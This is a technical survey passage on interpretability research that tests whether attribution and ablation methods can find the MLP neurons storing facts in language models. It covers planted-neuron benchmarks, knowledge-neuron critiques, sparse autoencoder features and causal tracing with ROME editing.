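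One group has six neurons, one in each of six layers, and after "an" it promotes words that begin with a vowel. On 8,000 texts ending in "an", zeroing the six gave a median KL of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. Keeping the six, plus four others that are nearly always important, and removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers gave a median KL of 0.053. Zeroing any one of the six did almost no damage, as in the redundant toy network.

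Zeroing the six neurons alone also did more damage than zeroing nearly all the MLP neurons in the six layers, including those six, which gave a median KL of 3.15. Apparently, some of the other neurons make words that do not fit after "an" more likely, and the six normally outweigh them.

For 10.3% of the test texts, at least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer. Only 3.3% had a group that passed across twelve or more layers. A text counts if any group passes on any combination of its layers, so even these figures describe only parts of the mechanism behind a prediction. Most of the groups that Shilov and colleagues give as examples handle grammar, word endings, fixed phrases, copying or arithmetic, and none retrieves a fact about the world.

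### Which results recur

The studies differ in what they remove and in what counts as success.

| Study | What the scores rank | Behaviour | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Faithfulness to Refusal* | Rows of weight matrices | Predicting text, refusing requests | Integrated gradients and LRP usually better than size-based scores |
| Yu and Ananiadou | MLP neurons | Answering factual questions | Scores for the answer better than size-based scores |
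| *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* | MLP neurons | Classifying texts | Integrated gradients better than random neurons in some cases |
| Arora and colleagues | MLP neurons at each position | Verb agreement | RelP better than integrated gradients |
| Shilov and colleagues | Groups of MLP neurons | Predicting varied texts | Groups of high-scoring neurons; in one case tested, far better than random |

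The most consistent result is that a score for a particular output should take that output into account. Activation size did badly on Yu and Ananiadou's factual questions, on refusals, and in Dai and colleagues' experiment with BERT. In each case the researchers wanted to change one answer or behaviour, and neurons that are active on most texts are unlikely to be specific to it. Activation size does better at finding parts that matter for text in general, as removing the top 5% of rows showed.

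Neither integrated gradients nor relevance propagation is consistently better, even within one model. In Llama 3.1 8B, integrated gradients was better at finding rows that the audit could remove safely, while RelP was better at finding Arora and colleagues' neurons for verb agreement. The experiments used opposite ends of the ranking and different units, outputs and replacement values. The audit's version of LRP also passes relevance through the attention weights, which RelP holds constant. Any of these differences could have changed which method did better.

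The ranking of methods can also change between tasks. In the two smallest Llama models, LRP was better than integrated gradients at finding rows that were dispensable for ordinary text. But in the chat versions of the same models, integrated gradients raised refusals more in nine of ten cases. Someone who relied on a benchmark on general text would have chosen the less effective method for changing refusals.

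Removing the top-ranked parts and keeping only those parts can favour different methods, even on the same prompts. Jantsch and colleagues showed this for input tokens, using factual prompts and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When they removed the top tokens, ranking by last-layer attention worked slightly better than their own method, leaving the correct answer with an average probability of about 5.3% rather than 5.8%. When they kept only the top tokens, their method was clearly better, with an average probability of 33.9% compared with 24.8% for attention.

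None of these studies compared integrated gradients, RelP and direct-contribution scores on the same factual questions while removing equal numbers of neurons. That would be the most useful comparison for MLP neurons and factual recall. Yu and Ananiadou list a comparison with gradient-based and causal methods as future work.

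## Tests in which the right neurons are known in advance

If removing ten neurons makes "Dublin" less likely, those neurons affect the answer. But a removal test can't show which other neurons the attribution method missed. Nobody has a list of the right neurons in an ordinary language model to check against, because training adjusts billions of weights at once and leaves no record of what each adjustment was for.

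Researchers can create a list of the right neurons by choosing, before training, which parts of a model may learn a piece of information. They can then count how many of those parts an attribution method finds and how many others it picks by mistake.

### Planting a sentence in chosen neurons

Chang and colleagues call their version of this test INJ, from "inject". They used 156 sentences defining things that became prominent in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models were trained on older data, so they had not seen these sentences. For each sentence, the test runs as follows.

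1. Take a fresh copy of the model and draw 1% or 0.1% of its MLP neurons at random from all layers.
2. Train only the output weights vᵢ of those neurons on the sentence and freeze everything else. Stop when the average loss is below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% per token.
3. Run an attribution method on the sentence and list its top k% of neurons in each layer.
4. Compute the recall, which is the share of the trained neurons that appear in the list.

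The comparison covered five methods. Zero-out removes one neuron at a time and measures how much the loss on the sentence rises. The activation score multiplies the size of the activation by the length of the output vector. Slimming and Hard Concrete are learned masks. The fifth is integrated gradients, in the version that scales all the neurons of a layer together, so its calculation differs from that of zero-out.

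The table gives recall in percent when 0.1% of neurons hold the sentence. The first number in each cell is for a list of 0.1% of neurons, and the second is for a list of 0.5%.

| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT2-XL (1.5B) | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4 / 93.7 | 47.5 / 68.0 | 48.5 / 86.7 | 46.4 / 82.3 |
| Slimming | 58.9 / 94.4 | 35.4 / 69.5 | 48.3 / 73.9 | 48.5 / 71.0 |
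| Zero-out | 54.1 / 90.9 | 14.3 / 31.9 | 16.5 / 26.6 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5 / 84.8 | 13.8 / 29.7 | 18.0 / 30.2 | 29.3 / 39.6 |
| Activation score | 11.1 / 51.5 | 7.5 / 30.6 | 21.6 / 52.5 | 34.0 / 59.5 |

A random list of 0.1% or 0.5% of the neurons would find about the same percentage of the trained ones. Every method did far better, and the masks did best. The test is slightly unfair to all the methods on the smallest model, where a 0.1% list has three neurons per layer. The number of trained neurons varies from layer to layer, so even a perfect ranking would find only about 78% of them.

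A method can also have high recall and still pick many wrong neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, about 524 neurons hold the sentence. Hard Concrete's longer list includes about 430 of them, but it has some 2,600 neurons in total, so more than four in five are wrong.

The results for integrated gradients depend on listing the same number of neurons in every layer. All the methods give higher scores to neurons in the lowest layers. When Chang and colleagues instead ranked neurons across the whole model, integrated gradients' recall for the shorter list in GPT2-XL fell from 13.8% to 2.5%. This matters because Dai and colleagues also apply one cut-off to the whole model. Using more integration steps is unlikely to help much, since increasing the number from 20 to as many as 300 brought no improvement on a few sequences reserved for tuning.

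Whether every trained neuron is a right answer is less clear than it looks. After training, neuron i adds

nᵢ(vᵢ + Δᵢ)

to the residual stream, where Δᵢ is the change in its output weights. The new information is in nᵢΔᵢ. If the neuron is barely active on the sentence, nᵢ is close to zero and the new weights do almost nothing, but a method that leaves the neuron out still loses recall. The opposite problem arises with an untrained neuron that helps with the sentence's grammar. It does affect the loss, and a method that lists it makes an "error".

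Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some trained neurons may not contribute. They argue that a model with fewer neurons to train is less able to leave any of them unused, and recall was indeed higher when 0.1% of neurons were trained than when 1% were. But we would also expect this if concentrated information is simply easier to find. A direct check would be to restore one neuron's original output weights and measure the loss. This removes only nᵢΔᵢ, whereas setting the activation to zero also removes whatever the neuron contributed before training.

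### Deleting text that a model already knows

The second test, DEL, uses text that the models memorised during pretraining. For each of the two Pythia models, Chang and colleagues collected 505 passages whose last 48 tokens the model reproduces almost exactly when given the first 32. For GPT2-XL, whose training data is not public, they searched by hand and found 105 texts, including famous quotations, poems, software licences and postal addresses. They set aside five texts per model for tuning the methods.

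For each text, they set the activations of the top 0.1% or 0.5% of neurons to zero in every layer except the lowest, where removing neurons damages all memorised text. Then they measured how many tokens the model still predicted correctly in the target text and in all the other memorised texts. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points after removing 0.5% of neurons, first for the target and then for the others.

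| Method | GPT2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 / 4.8 | 53.2 / 10.5 | 57.7 / 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 / 6.4 | 45.1 / 7.0 | 48.7 / 11.3 |
| Zero-out | 46.1 / 4.8 | 25.9 / 2.5 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 / 3.4 | 30.3 / 2.1 | 32.3 / 4.9 |
| Activation score | 29.5 / 4.7 | 25.5 / 6.1 | 26.8 / 8.1 |
| Random | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

After the roughly 2,500 neurons that Hard Concrete selected for a passage were removed, Pythia-6.9B could no longer reproduce about 28 of the passage's 48 tokens. It also lost about 7 of 48 tokens in other passages, on average. Perplexity on random text rose only from 5.24 to 5.76, so general damage to the model does not fully explain the loss of memorised text.

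Integrated gradients erased less, so a fairer test of its apparently greater specificity is to compare removals that erase about the same amount. In Pythia-2.8B, the target lost about 30 points whether Hard Concrete removed 0.1% of neurons or integrated gradients removed 0.5%, while the others lost 3.7 points with Hard Concrete and 2.1 with integrated gradients. In Pythia-6.9B, with the same two removals, the target lost 29.2 and 32.3 points, and the others lost 3.8 and 4.9. Neither method is clearly more specific, although integrated gradients needed to remove five times as many neurons.

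Removing the neurons for one text tended to damage the model's recall of related texts. In GPT2-XL, removing Hard Concrete's neurons for one postal address also harmed recall of other addresses, and something similar happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The methods also picked neurons that mattered for both the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets. Chang and colleagues suggest that Hard Concrete may fail to isolate the neurons for one text, or that the model may use the same neurons for related texts, in which case no method could separate them. They found web pages that quote several poems and books together, which might lead a model to store them together.

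DEL can't distinguish between these explanations. INJ can't either in its present form, because it plants only one sentence in each copy of a model. Planting two related sentences in separate sets of neurons in the same copy would help, because shared storage would then be a much less likely explanation if a method confused the two sets.

### Why the masks did best in both tests

Chang and colleagues argue that masks perform best because they learn which neurons to keep together, while the other methods consider neurons individually. The zero-out results support this. Zero-out measures the exact effect of removing each neuron alone, yet in DEL, removing the neurons it listed erased less than removing those the masks listed. The effects of single removals are evidently a poor guide to the effect of removing hundreds of neurons at once, as one would expect if some neurons can replace others.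 Zero-out is also by far the slowest method, taking 8.5 hours for one passage in Pythia-6.9B, while Hard Concrete takes about a minute.

They also conclude that the two tests rank all five methods in the same order, with the activation score last. This holds less well, because in both Pythia models, with 0.1% of neurons trained, the activation score had higher recall than integrated gradients at every cut-off, but removing the neurons it picked erased less in DEL. Perhaps training lengthened the output vectors of the neurons chosen for training, which would raise this score directly. If so, the method partly detected this lengthening, which may not occur when text is learned in pretraining.

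The results of the two tests do agree about masks, but they are not fully independent. Both tests use long texts that the model must repeat word for word, cover only MLP neurons, and take an equal share of neurons from each layer, so a method that suits these conditions will do well on both.

### Wrong labels confined to two layers

The part of the model known in advance can also be a set of layers. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, studied how four small 12-layer models memorise wrong labels in tasks such as sentiment classification. They gave 15% of the training examples a random wrong label, which a model can reproduce only by memorising it. In a control experiment, they trained the whole model on a task without planted errors, but trained only two layers (1 and 2, 6 and 7, or 11 and 12) on the task with wrong labels.

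They then used four methods to look for those two layers:

- **Swapping** replaces layers with the corresponding ones from a model trained on the correct labels, and checks whether the wrong labels are forgotten.
- **Retraining** resets layers to their pretrained weights and trains them again on correctly labelled examples only.
- **Gradients** measure how strongly each layer would have to change for the model to forget the wrong labels.
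- **Probing** trains a small classifier to tell from a layer's activations whether an example has a wrong label, and looks for the layer where its performance rises.

Swapping and retraining almost always gave the highest score to one of the two right layers. Gradients and probing did so just over 60% of the time, while guessing would succeed 17% of the time. In Pythia, the gradient method barely did better than guessing. Dankers and Titov advise against relying on gradients alone. They also point out that their control especially suits swapping and retraining, because the control freezes whole layers and both methods also change whole layers at a time.

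The gradient method measures how weights would have to change and gives one number per layer, so it differs from an attribution score for neurons. The result is still a warning, because finding two layers out of 12 is far easier than finding 500 neurons out of 500,000. Swapping can't easily replace the gradient method for facts, because it needs a second model that had the same training except for the fact in question.

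### The part of a public benchmark with a known answer

*MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods on common tasks and keeps a public leaderboard. The correct circuit is known in advance for only one of its models, a small transformer with six layers and four attention heads per layer. The benchmark's creators specified a circuit and trained the model to use it to find the person who receives an object. Methods score the edges between the model's components and are compared by AUROC, the probability that a random edge from the circuit scores higher than a random edge outside it. A perfect ranking gets 1 and an uninformative one about 0.5.

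The other models in this part of the benchmark are ordinary ones, such as GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1 8B. For these, the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from a method's top-scoring edges, from 0.1% of all edges upwards, replaces everything outside with activations from a second prompt, and computes the faithfulness f of each circuit. Two measures summarise the results:

CPR = area under f, over the share k of edges kept

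CMD = area between f and 1, over the same range

CPR is high if the circuits strongly favour the right answer, even if they favour it more than the full model does. CMD is 0 if circuits of every size match the full model. Both are refined sufficiency tests that don't require knowing the right circuit.

A low CMD is weak evidence that a method has found a small circuit. CMD is an ordinary area over k, so circuits with fewer than 1% of the edges contribute at most 0.01 to it. If a method's circuits did nothing up to 1% and worked perfectly from 2%, its CMD would be about 0.015, which would look excellent in the table below.

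The table compares the two kinds of evidence on the same task. EAP is attribution patching applied to edges, and the two EAP-IG methods add integrated gradients.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 Small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, measured from averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| UGS, a learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP, measured from a second prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
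| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Attribution patching on single output coordinates | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Gradient methods recover much of the known circuit. The best of them, EAP-IG-activations, applies to edges the type of score that Dai and colleagues used for neurons. But other methods rank differently in the two columns. Exact patching has the lowest CMD in GPT-2 Small but the worst AUROC on the known circuit, while EAP measured from averages does well on the known circuit and badly in GPT-2 Small. So a method that scores well on a sufficiency test may not recover a known mechanism, at least in a different model.

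The result for exact patching is strange, because this method measures the effect of each edge without approximation. The paper suggests that the method may have been given too few examples, and that the effects of single edges may not predict their joint effect. Neither explains why it ranks the right edges below the wrong ones. Reversing its ranking would give an AUROC of 0.72. One possible cause is that the edges were ranked by signed score, which would put the circuit's edges at the bottom if most of them had negative scores and the other edges had scores near zero.

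Newer methods have improved the results on ordinary models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports entries from three teams. One team averaged the scores of three EAP variants and a learned mask, which raised CPR in GPT-2 Small to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. Another recomputed the scores on resampled prompts and dropped edges whose sign kept changing. This method's CMD usually matched or beat that of the older methods, but it was worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, at 0.45 compared with 0.09 for EAP. Arora and colleagues later tested RelP on Llama-3.1, where its average CMD was 0.08, the same as EAP and slightly better than the 0.10 of EAP-IG-inputs.

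None of these newer results comes from the model with the known circuit. The highest published AUROC for that model in these comparisons is still the 0.81 from the original paper. The methods tested on it rank edges between whole attention heads and MLPs, so the results provide no direct evidence on single MLP neurons.

The other half of *MIB* looks for where a model represents a particular quantity, such as the carried 1 in an addition. It also includes facts about cities, like which continent Paris is on. However, the "answer" here is the researchers' hypothesis about how the model solves the task. In Llama-3.1, the best alignment for the carried 1 predicts the model's output in only 65% of interventions. This could be because the method failed or because the model doesn't add the way people learn to at school.

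### Whether planted information resembles learned facts

The main objection to all these tests is that planted information may be unlike a fact learned in pretraining. In INJ, a model memorises one sentence in randomly chosen neurons while all its other weights stay fixed. During pretraining, the text would have included "Dublin is the capital of Ireland" in many wordings, mixed with billions of other sentences, and each occurrence could change every weight, including the attention weights and the neurons' input weights. Chang and colleagues themselves distinguish memorising a text from knowing a fact, which a person or a model can express in many ways.

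Dankers and Titov's main experiment supports the objection. When they let all 12 layers learn the wrong labels, changing any single layer usually made the model forget fewer than 15% of them. In the two tasks they examined most closely, they had to change 7 to 10 layers to undo the memorisation completely. The methods that had almost perfectly identified the two planted layers found no such concentration in models that could use every layer. These were wrong labels learned in fine-tuning, though, and facts might behave differently.

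A method that recovers 90% of the planted neurons can find a small set of changed neurons when nothing else has changed, which is a useful minimum. It might not find 90% of the neurons behind the answer "Dublin", because the relevant weights may be more numerous and lie partly in attention, and other weights may be able to substitute for them.

Failure on planted neurons is usually more informative than success, because planting makes the problem easier in most respects. In GPT2-XL, integrated gradients found only 14% of the planted neurons when its list was about as long as the planted set. Anyone who trusts it to find the neurons that store a fact learned in pretraining needs a reason to expect better results there. One possible reason is that random placement can put the sentence in neurons that hardly respond to it, whereas pretraining may use neurons that already respond to Ireland or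 to capitals, and these could be easier to find. Another is that integrated gradients measures influence on the output, so it may correctly give high scores to neurons that help with the sentence but did not learn it. In that case, low recall would be evidence against using the method to find stored information, but not against using it to measure influence.

Chang and colleagues reply to the objection that they train the chosen neurons with the same objective as in pretraining, to imitate how models normally learn. They also present DEL as the complement to INJ, since it uses text that the model learned naturally. Masks did best in both tests, which is a good reason to think that their advantage isn't an artefact of planting. But DEL has no list of right neurons, so it can't confirm that the recall figures hold for text learned naturally, and both tests concern verbatim text. Repeating INJ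 with other random neurons, or with about twice as many sentences, hardly changed the results for GPT-2. This makes the figures more reliable, but it doesn't address how unnatural the planted text is.

INJ also gives some evidence about what happens when information is less concentrated. The table shows recall, in percent, when the list is as long as the planted set.

| Method and model | 0.1% of neurons trained | 1% of neurons trained |
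|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete, GPT2-XL | 47.5 | 29.7 |
| Hard Concrete, Pythia-6.9B | 46.4 | 36.8 |
| Integrated gradients, GPT2-XL | 13.8 | 4.3 |
| Integrated gradients, Pythia-6.9B | 29.3 | 12.8 |

Recall fell in every case, even though a random list would have ten times the recall with the larger set. If pretraining spreads a fact over even more weights, recall on natural facts could well be lower than any figure in the table. Researchers could test this by planting the same fact through many different wordings, in larger sets of neurons, and letting attention change too. They could then check how quickly recall falls as the training becomes more like pretraining.

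## Whether influential neurons store the fact

For a fact that a model learned in pretraining, researchers usually know only that changing certain neurons changes the answer. To conclude that those neurons store the fact, they need three further premises:

1. The neurons matter for this fact in particular, and not for capitals, city names or text in general.
2. The neurons' own weights supply the information. They don't merely pass on something that other parts of the model have already retrieved.
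3. The weights supply the fact itself, and not only a tendency to continue one kind of sentence with one word.

Ablation on a single prompt can't establish any of these. The table below compares three imaginary neurons. The lookup neuron responds to questions about Ireland's capital and promotes "Dublin". The amplifier responds whenever the residual stream already favours "Dublin", and promotes it further. The capitals neuron responds to any question about a capital and promotes the names of capitals.

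| Effect on the right answer of removing | Lookup neuron | Amplifier | Capitals neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Ireland is" (Dublin) | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |
| "James Joyce was born in the city of" (Dublin) | No change | Less likely | No change |
| "The capital of France is" (Paris) | No change | No change | Less likely |

All three neurons could have the same attribution score and ablation effect on the Ireland prompt, but only the lookup neuron's weights connect Ireland with Dublin. To tell the neurons apart, researchers need to test them on prompts about other capitals and on prompts where "Dublin" is the answer for another reason.

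### The same search finds neurons for grammar

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* applies Dai and colleagues' search to grammar. The researchers used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs, one grammatical and one not, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". They hid the determiner ("those") and looked for neurons that scored high when BERT filled it in. One neuron in BERT's tenth layer turned up for every noun with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". Another, in the eleventh layer, turned up for most nouns with "this" or "that" and for none with the plural forms.

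Setting the plural neuron to zero made most singular words more likely and plural words less likely, including "two" and "several", which were not used in the search. The search alone did not isolate these two neurons, as a third also appeared for about 90% of nouns with "this" or "that". The researchers excluded the third neuron because suppressing it did not clearly separate singular from plural.

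They also compared how consistently the scores pointed to the same neurons for grammar and for facts. They scaled the attribution scores from each of n prompts to a vector of length 1, stacked the vectors into a matrix, and took its largest singular value σ₁:

R² = (σ₁² − 1) / (n − 1)

R² is 1 if all the vectors are identical (σ₁² = n) and 0 if they are all orthogonal. In BERT, R² was between 0.55 and 0.67 for eight sets of grammar sentences and between 0.21 and 0.87 for relations such as "capital of". The researchers conclude that grammar and facts are similarly localised. The ranges also overlap in LLaMA-2, but not in GPT-2, where the four grammar sets scored 0.15 to 0.24 and the relations 0.27 to 0.76, so their conclusion is too broad.

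Even so, finding the same small set of neurons across prompts is clearly not specific evidence that they store a fact. This removes one argument for storage but doesn't rule storage out, since MLP weights could hold both grammar and facts.

The plural neuron's effects did not quite follow the rules of grammar either. Suppressing it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is correct before a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more common before plurals. The researchers infer that such neurons track which words tend to occur together. A supposed knowledge neuron might likewise respond to "Ireland" and "Dublin" appearing together, whatever the sentence means. However, the two neurons that Dai and colleagues found for Ireland's capital responded much more strongly to a statement of the fact than to a mere mention of both places, which is evidence against this reading.

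Suppressing the neurons changed the determiners' probabilities a lot but had little effect on how often BERT gave the correct one the higher probability. The paper divides each change by the smaller of the probabilities before and after suppression, so its figure of −158% for "those" means a fall of about 61%, and +316% for "this" means a rise to about four times the original value. Across four sets, the share of sentences in which the correct determiner had the higher probability fell by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points, from original values between 97% and 100%.

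For facts, the researchers cite tests from *Editing Large Language Models*, a 2023 comparison by Yunzhi Yao and colleagues. One of these tests is reliability, the percentage of edits after which the model gives the new answer.

| Reliability of edits to knowledge neurons | T5-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| ZsRE (questions) | 22.51% | 11.34% |
| CounterFact (false statements to be inserted) | 47.86% | 1.66% |

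The researchers argue that if a change in probability measures how much knowledge a neuron stores, these neurons don't store enough to determine the answer. They regard the neurons as places where information is concentrated, and think the rest of the model determines the final answer. This is a good argument against the claim that a fact is stored only in a handful of neurons, but a weaker one against the claim that those neurons store part of it. A neuron could hold a tenth of what the model uses to answer "Dublin", and suppressing it would then rarely change the answer.

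### Neurons that recur for unrelated facts

*Darkness Visible* presents more direct evidence against storage, from the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. Dai and colleagues' method ranked eight neurons there in the top 20 for most of the 20 factual prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au" (the symbol for gold). Three of the eight are active on 79% to 88% of tokens in ordinary Wikipedia text.

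*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* lists 20 distinct last-layer neurons for grammatical gender and number in the same version of GPT-2. Four of them (numbers 1611, 2044, 2173 and 2910) are also among the eight recurring neurons, whereas random sets of 8 and 20 neurons from this layer would share only 0.05 on average. Neither paper makes this comparison, but the overlap suggests that in this layer the method tends to return certain influential neurons whatever the task.

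More surprisingly, ablating the top 20 neurons for each prompt by setting them to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose by 0.3 to 24.3 points for 17 prompts, hardly changed for two, and fell by 2.1 points for one. According to the author, these neurons make common words such as "the" and "and" more likely, so removing them raises the probability of a factual answer that attention has already brought to this position.

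But positive scores should predict a fall in the answer's probability, not a rise. If integrated gradients moves one neuron at a time from zero, the score equals the fall in probability from zeroing that neuron. The paper does not explain whether it ranked neurons by signed score or by absolute value. If it used absolute values, the lists would include neurons that lower the answer's probability, and a rise would be unsurprising. The experiment would then have little bearing on the neurons that Dai and colleagues select, which all have positive scores because the cut-off is a fraction of the highest score.

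If the ranking did use signed scores, the rise must come from how the neurons act together or from how the program computed the scores. Later layers can't be responsible, because only normalisation and the conversion to probabilities follow the last MLP. Normalisation may have scaled up the remaining contributions, or the program may have scaled all the neurons together when it computed the scores. The simplest explanation for a rise on 17 of 20 prompts seems to be that the ranking ignored the sign, and it should be possible to check this in the released code.

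The experiment also has no control with random neurons. A control matched for activity would be particularly useful, since Yu and Ananiadou found that removing the ten most active neurons slightly raised the average probability of correct answers in Llama-7B. The author also copied the top 20 activations from the prompt about one country's capital to the prompt about another, for five pairs of countries, and this never transferred the fact. The result adds little evidence, because the neurons may be about equally active on both prompts.

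A test on 160 prompts provides stronger evidence. The author added up the contributions of the layer's remaining 3,040 or so neurons, leaving out the rest of the residual stream. The correct answer reached the top ten for only 18 prompts, and for none of the 15 about capitals, so the last MLP apparently cannot produce a capital by itself. This is little evidence about earlier layers. Attention may bring "Paris" to the last position, but an MLP in a middle layer could have retrieved it first, and the paper cites work by Geva and others in which middle-layer MLPs promote correct answers.

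The conclusion therefore applies to one layer of a 124-million-parameter model. It comes from a preprint by a single author, who leaves open whether the neurons Dai and colleagues found in BERT behave the same way. The recurrence of the same neurons is convincing evidence that a neuron can score highly without storing the fact. The 8-point rise needs to be retested with signed scores and matched controls.

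### Neurons for a relation or a gender

Some neurons are specific to a group of facts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons tied to a relation, such as "company and its chief executive", in two Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They ranked neurons by how well their average activation, rather than an attribution score, distinguished prompts about one relation from prompts about others. They counted every output of the MLP's three weight matrices as a neuron, which gives 835,584 neurons in the smaller model.

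The test covered 12 relations, with 50 facts for each whose subjects did not appear in the prompts used to select the neurons. Setting a relation's top 3,000 neurons to zero clearly lowered accuracy for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Storing the facts in the selection prompts can't explain this effect on questions about new people or companies. The neurons more plausibly help the model identify what kind of answer a question calls for.

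The neurons' effects also don't depend much on the wording. Liu and colleagues selected the neurons using only English prompts, but zeroing them lowered accuracy in most of the five other languages tested. However, the neurons are only partly specific to their relation. The sets for occupations and sports positions shared 297 neurons, compared with about 11 expected by chance. Zeroing the neurons for one relation sometimes worsened the model's answers about a loosely related one and sometimes improved them, and these effects differed between the two models.

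Facts within the same relation depended on different numbers of neurons. Zeroing 50 neurons cut accuracy on stars' constellations from 80% to 50%, but accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20% after zeroing 50,000. Liu and colleagues also examined 103 questions that the model answered correctly with 1,000 neurons off but not with 3,000 off. Turning off only the additional 2,000 broke 25 of these answers. The model lost the other 78 only when both groups were off, so neither group was indispensable for those answers. This is consistent with the model spreading its support for an answer over many neurons, whether or not one group can compensate for losing the other.

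*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) found neurons that affect both factual gender, such as the link between "sister" and "she", and stereotypes, such as the link between "nurse" and "she". The factual links concern the meanings of words rather than the world. Veloso and Schütze used integrated gradients on stereotype prompts to choose 50 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, then set them to zero. The table gives the expected answer's share of the total probability assigned to that answer, the opposite-gender answer and a neutral word.

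| | Before | After | Fall in percentage points | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype prompts | 67.7% | 47.0% | 20.6 | 0.86 |
| Factual prompts | 91.5% | 79.9% | 11.6 | 1.00 |

The neurons look partly specific to stereotypes when the effect is measured in percentage points, but the factual answers lost slightly more in log-odds. Although these log-odds are rough because they come from averages, they give no evidence that the neurons affect stereotypes more than facts.

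Zeroing random neurons had no significant effect. When Veloso and Schütze zeroed only neurons that appeared for stereotypes and not for factual gender, the effect was weaker and did not change the model's predictions. In Olmo-7B, the other model they studied, one last-layer neuron scores high for both, whether the pronoun depends on a name, a word like "sister" or a stereotype. Its output weights promote words such as "spokesman" and "handsome" and suppress "she" and "her". The neuron seems to supply gender in general, much as the imaginary capitals neuron supplies capitals.

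### Whether learned features separate facts better

If one neuron takes part in many facts, single neurons may be the wrong unit. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared neurons with features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector h as a combination of a few directions out of a large set:

f = σ(W·h + b)

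Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, and most entries are zero. A second matrix maps f to h′, an approximation of the original vector. One feature usually corresponds to a pattern across many neurons.

In two Gemma-2 models, removing the most active features of the residual stream after the MLP lowered the probability of correct answers by about 85%. Removing knowledge neurons lowered it by a little under half. To test how well features and neurons separate relations, Chen and colleagues took those associated with facts from five relations, then varied how many of 2,591 input facts came from those relations. When none did, the features were almost inactive but the neurons were still clearly active. As the share rose, the features' average activation rose steadily, while the neurons' hardly changed.

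The comparison between features and neurons is somewhat uneven. Chen and colleagues chose features by activation and neurons by an attribution method. To remove a feature, they set it to zero and replaced h with the reconstruction h′, so reconstruction errors may account for part of the damage. The residual stream also contains everything that attention and earlier layers have added, so features of the MLP activations are a fairer match for neurons. Removing those features lowered the probability by roughly 77%, which is still a large advantage over neurons.

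The separation test used relations because Chen and colleagues considered results for individual facts unreliable, so it doesn't establish that features can distinguish Ireland's capital from France's. They did test particular facts in another experiment, where they trained the models on 1,500 invented private facts, such as identity numbers, and tried to erase them. Weight changes guided by features erased the facts for about 70% of reworded questions, compared with 25% for changes guided by neurons, and did less damage to unrelated answers.

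Features plausibly explain why neurons separate facts poorly, but they don't show where the facts are stored. A feature describes an activation, and one that represents "Dublin" could be active because an MLP retrieved the answer or because attention copied it from another position.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Causal tracing is meant to follow a fact through a model. Researchers corrupt the subject of a prompt, then restore original activations. An activation's indirect effect is how much restoring it raises the probability of the answer. Meng and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, using prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is "Seattle". They found that restoring MLP activations had the most effect at the subject in middle layers, and restoring attention activations at the end of the prompt in late layers. They proposed that a middle-layer MLP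 retrieves the fact and attention then copies it to the output.

The grammar study repeated the experiment in GPT2-XL. For subject-verb agreement, the order was reversed, with the strongest MLP effects at layers 30 to 35 and the strongest attention effects around layer 25. For people's birthplaces, the result resembled the original, with another, weaker MLP effect late in the model. The researchers conclude that the division of labour is less stable than Meng and colleagues thought. The birthplace result is weak evidence for this, because the average effects were at most about two millionths. The model evidently gave these answers hardly any probability to begin with.

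A large indirect effect means that an activation carries enough information to restore the answer. That information may have come from an earlier layer, and it must have if the activation that restores "Seattle" is a late one at the end of the prompt. Causal tracing can narrow down the path the information takes, but it can't identify the weights that link the subject to the answer. It also restores thousands of MLP neurons at once, so it doesn't show that a few of them store the fact.

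Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), adds the product of two vectors to an MLP's output matrix W:

W′ = W + u·kᵀ

If the layer's neurons have activations n, the edit changes the layer's output by (k · n)u. The vector k determines which prompts trigger the change, and u determines what the change adds to the output. The edit changes the output weights of neuron i by kᵢu, so it can slightly alter every neuron in the layer.

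In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues tested whether editing a fact works best where causal tracing indicates it is stored. According to *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, they found discrepancies between causal tracing results and the effects of editing with ROME. They concluded that understanding a model's mechanism better may not always help in changing its behaviour.

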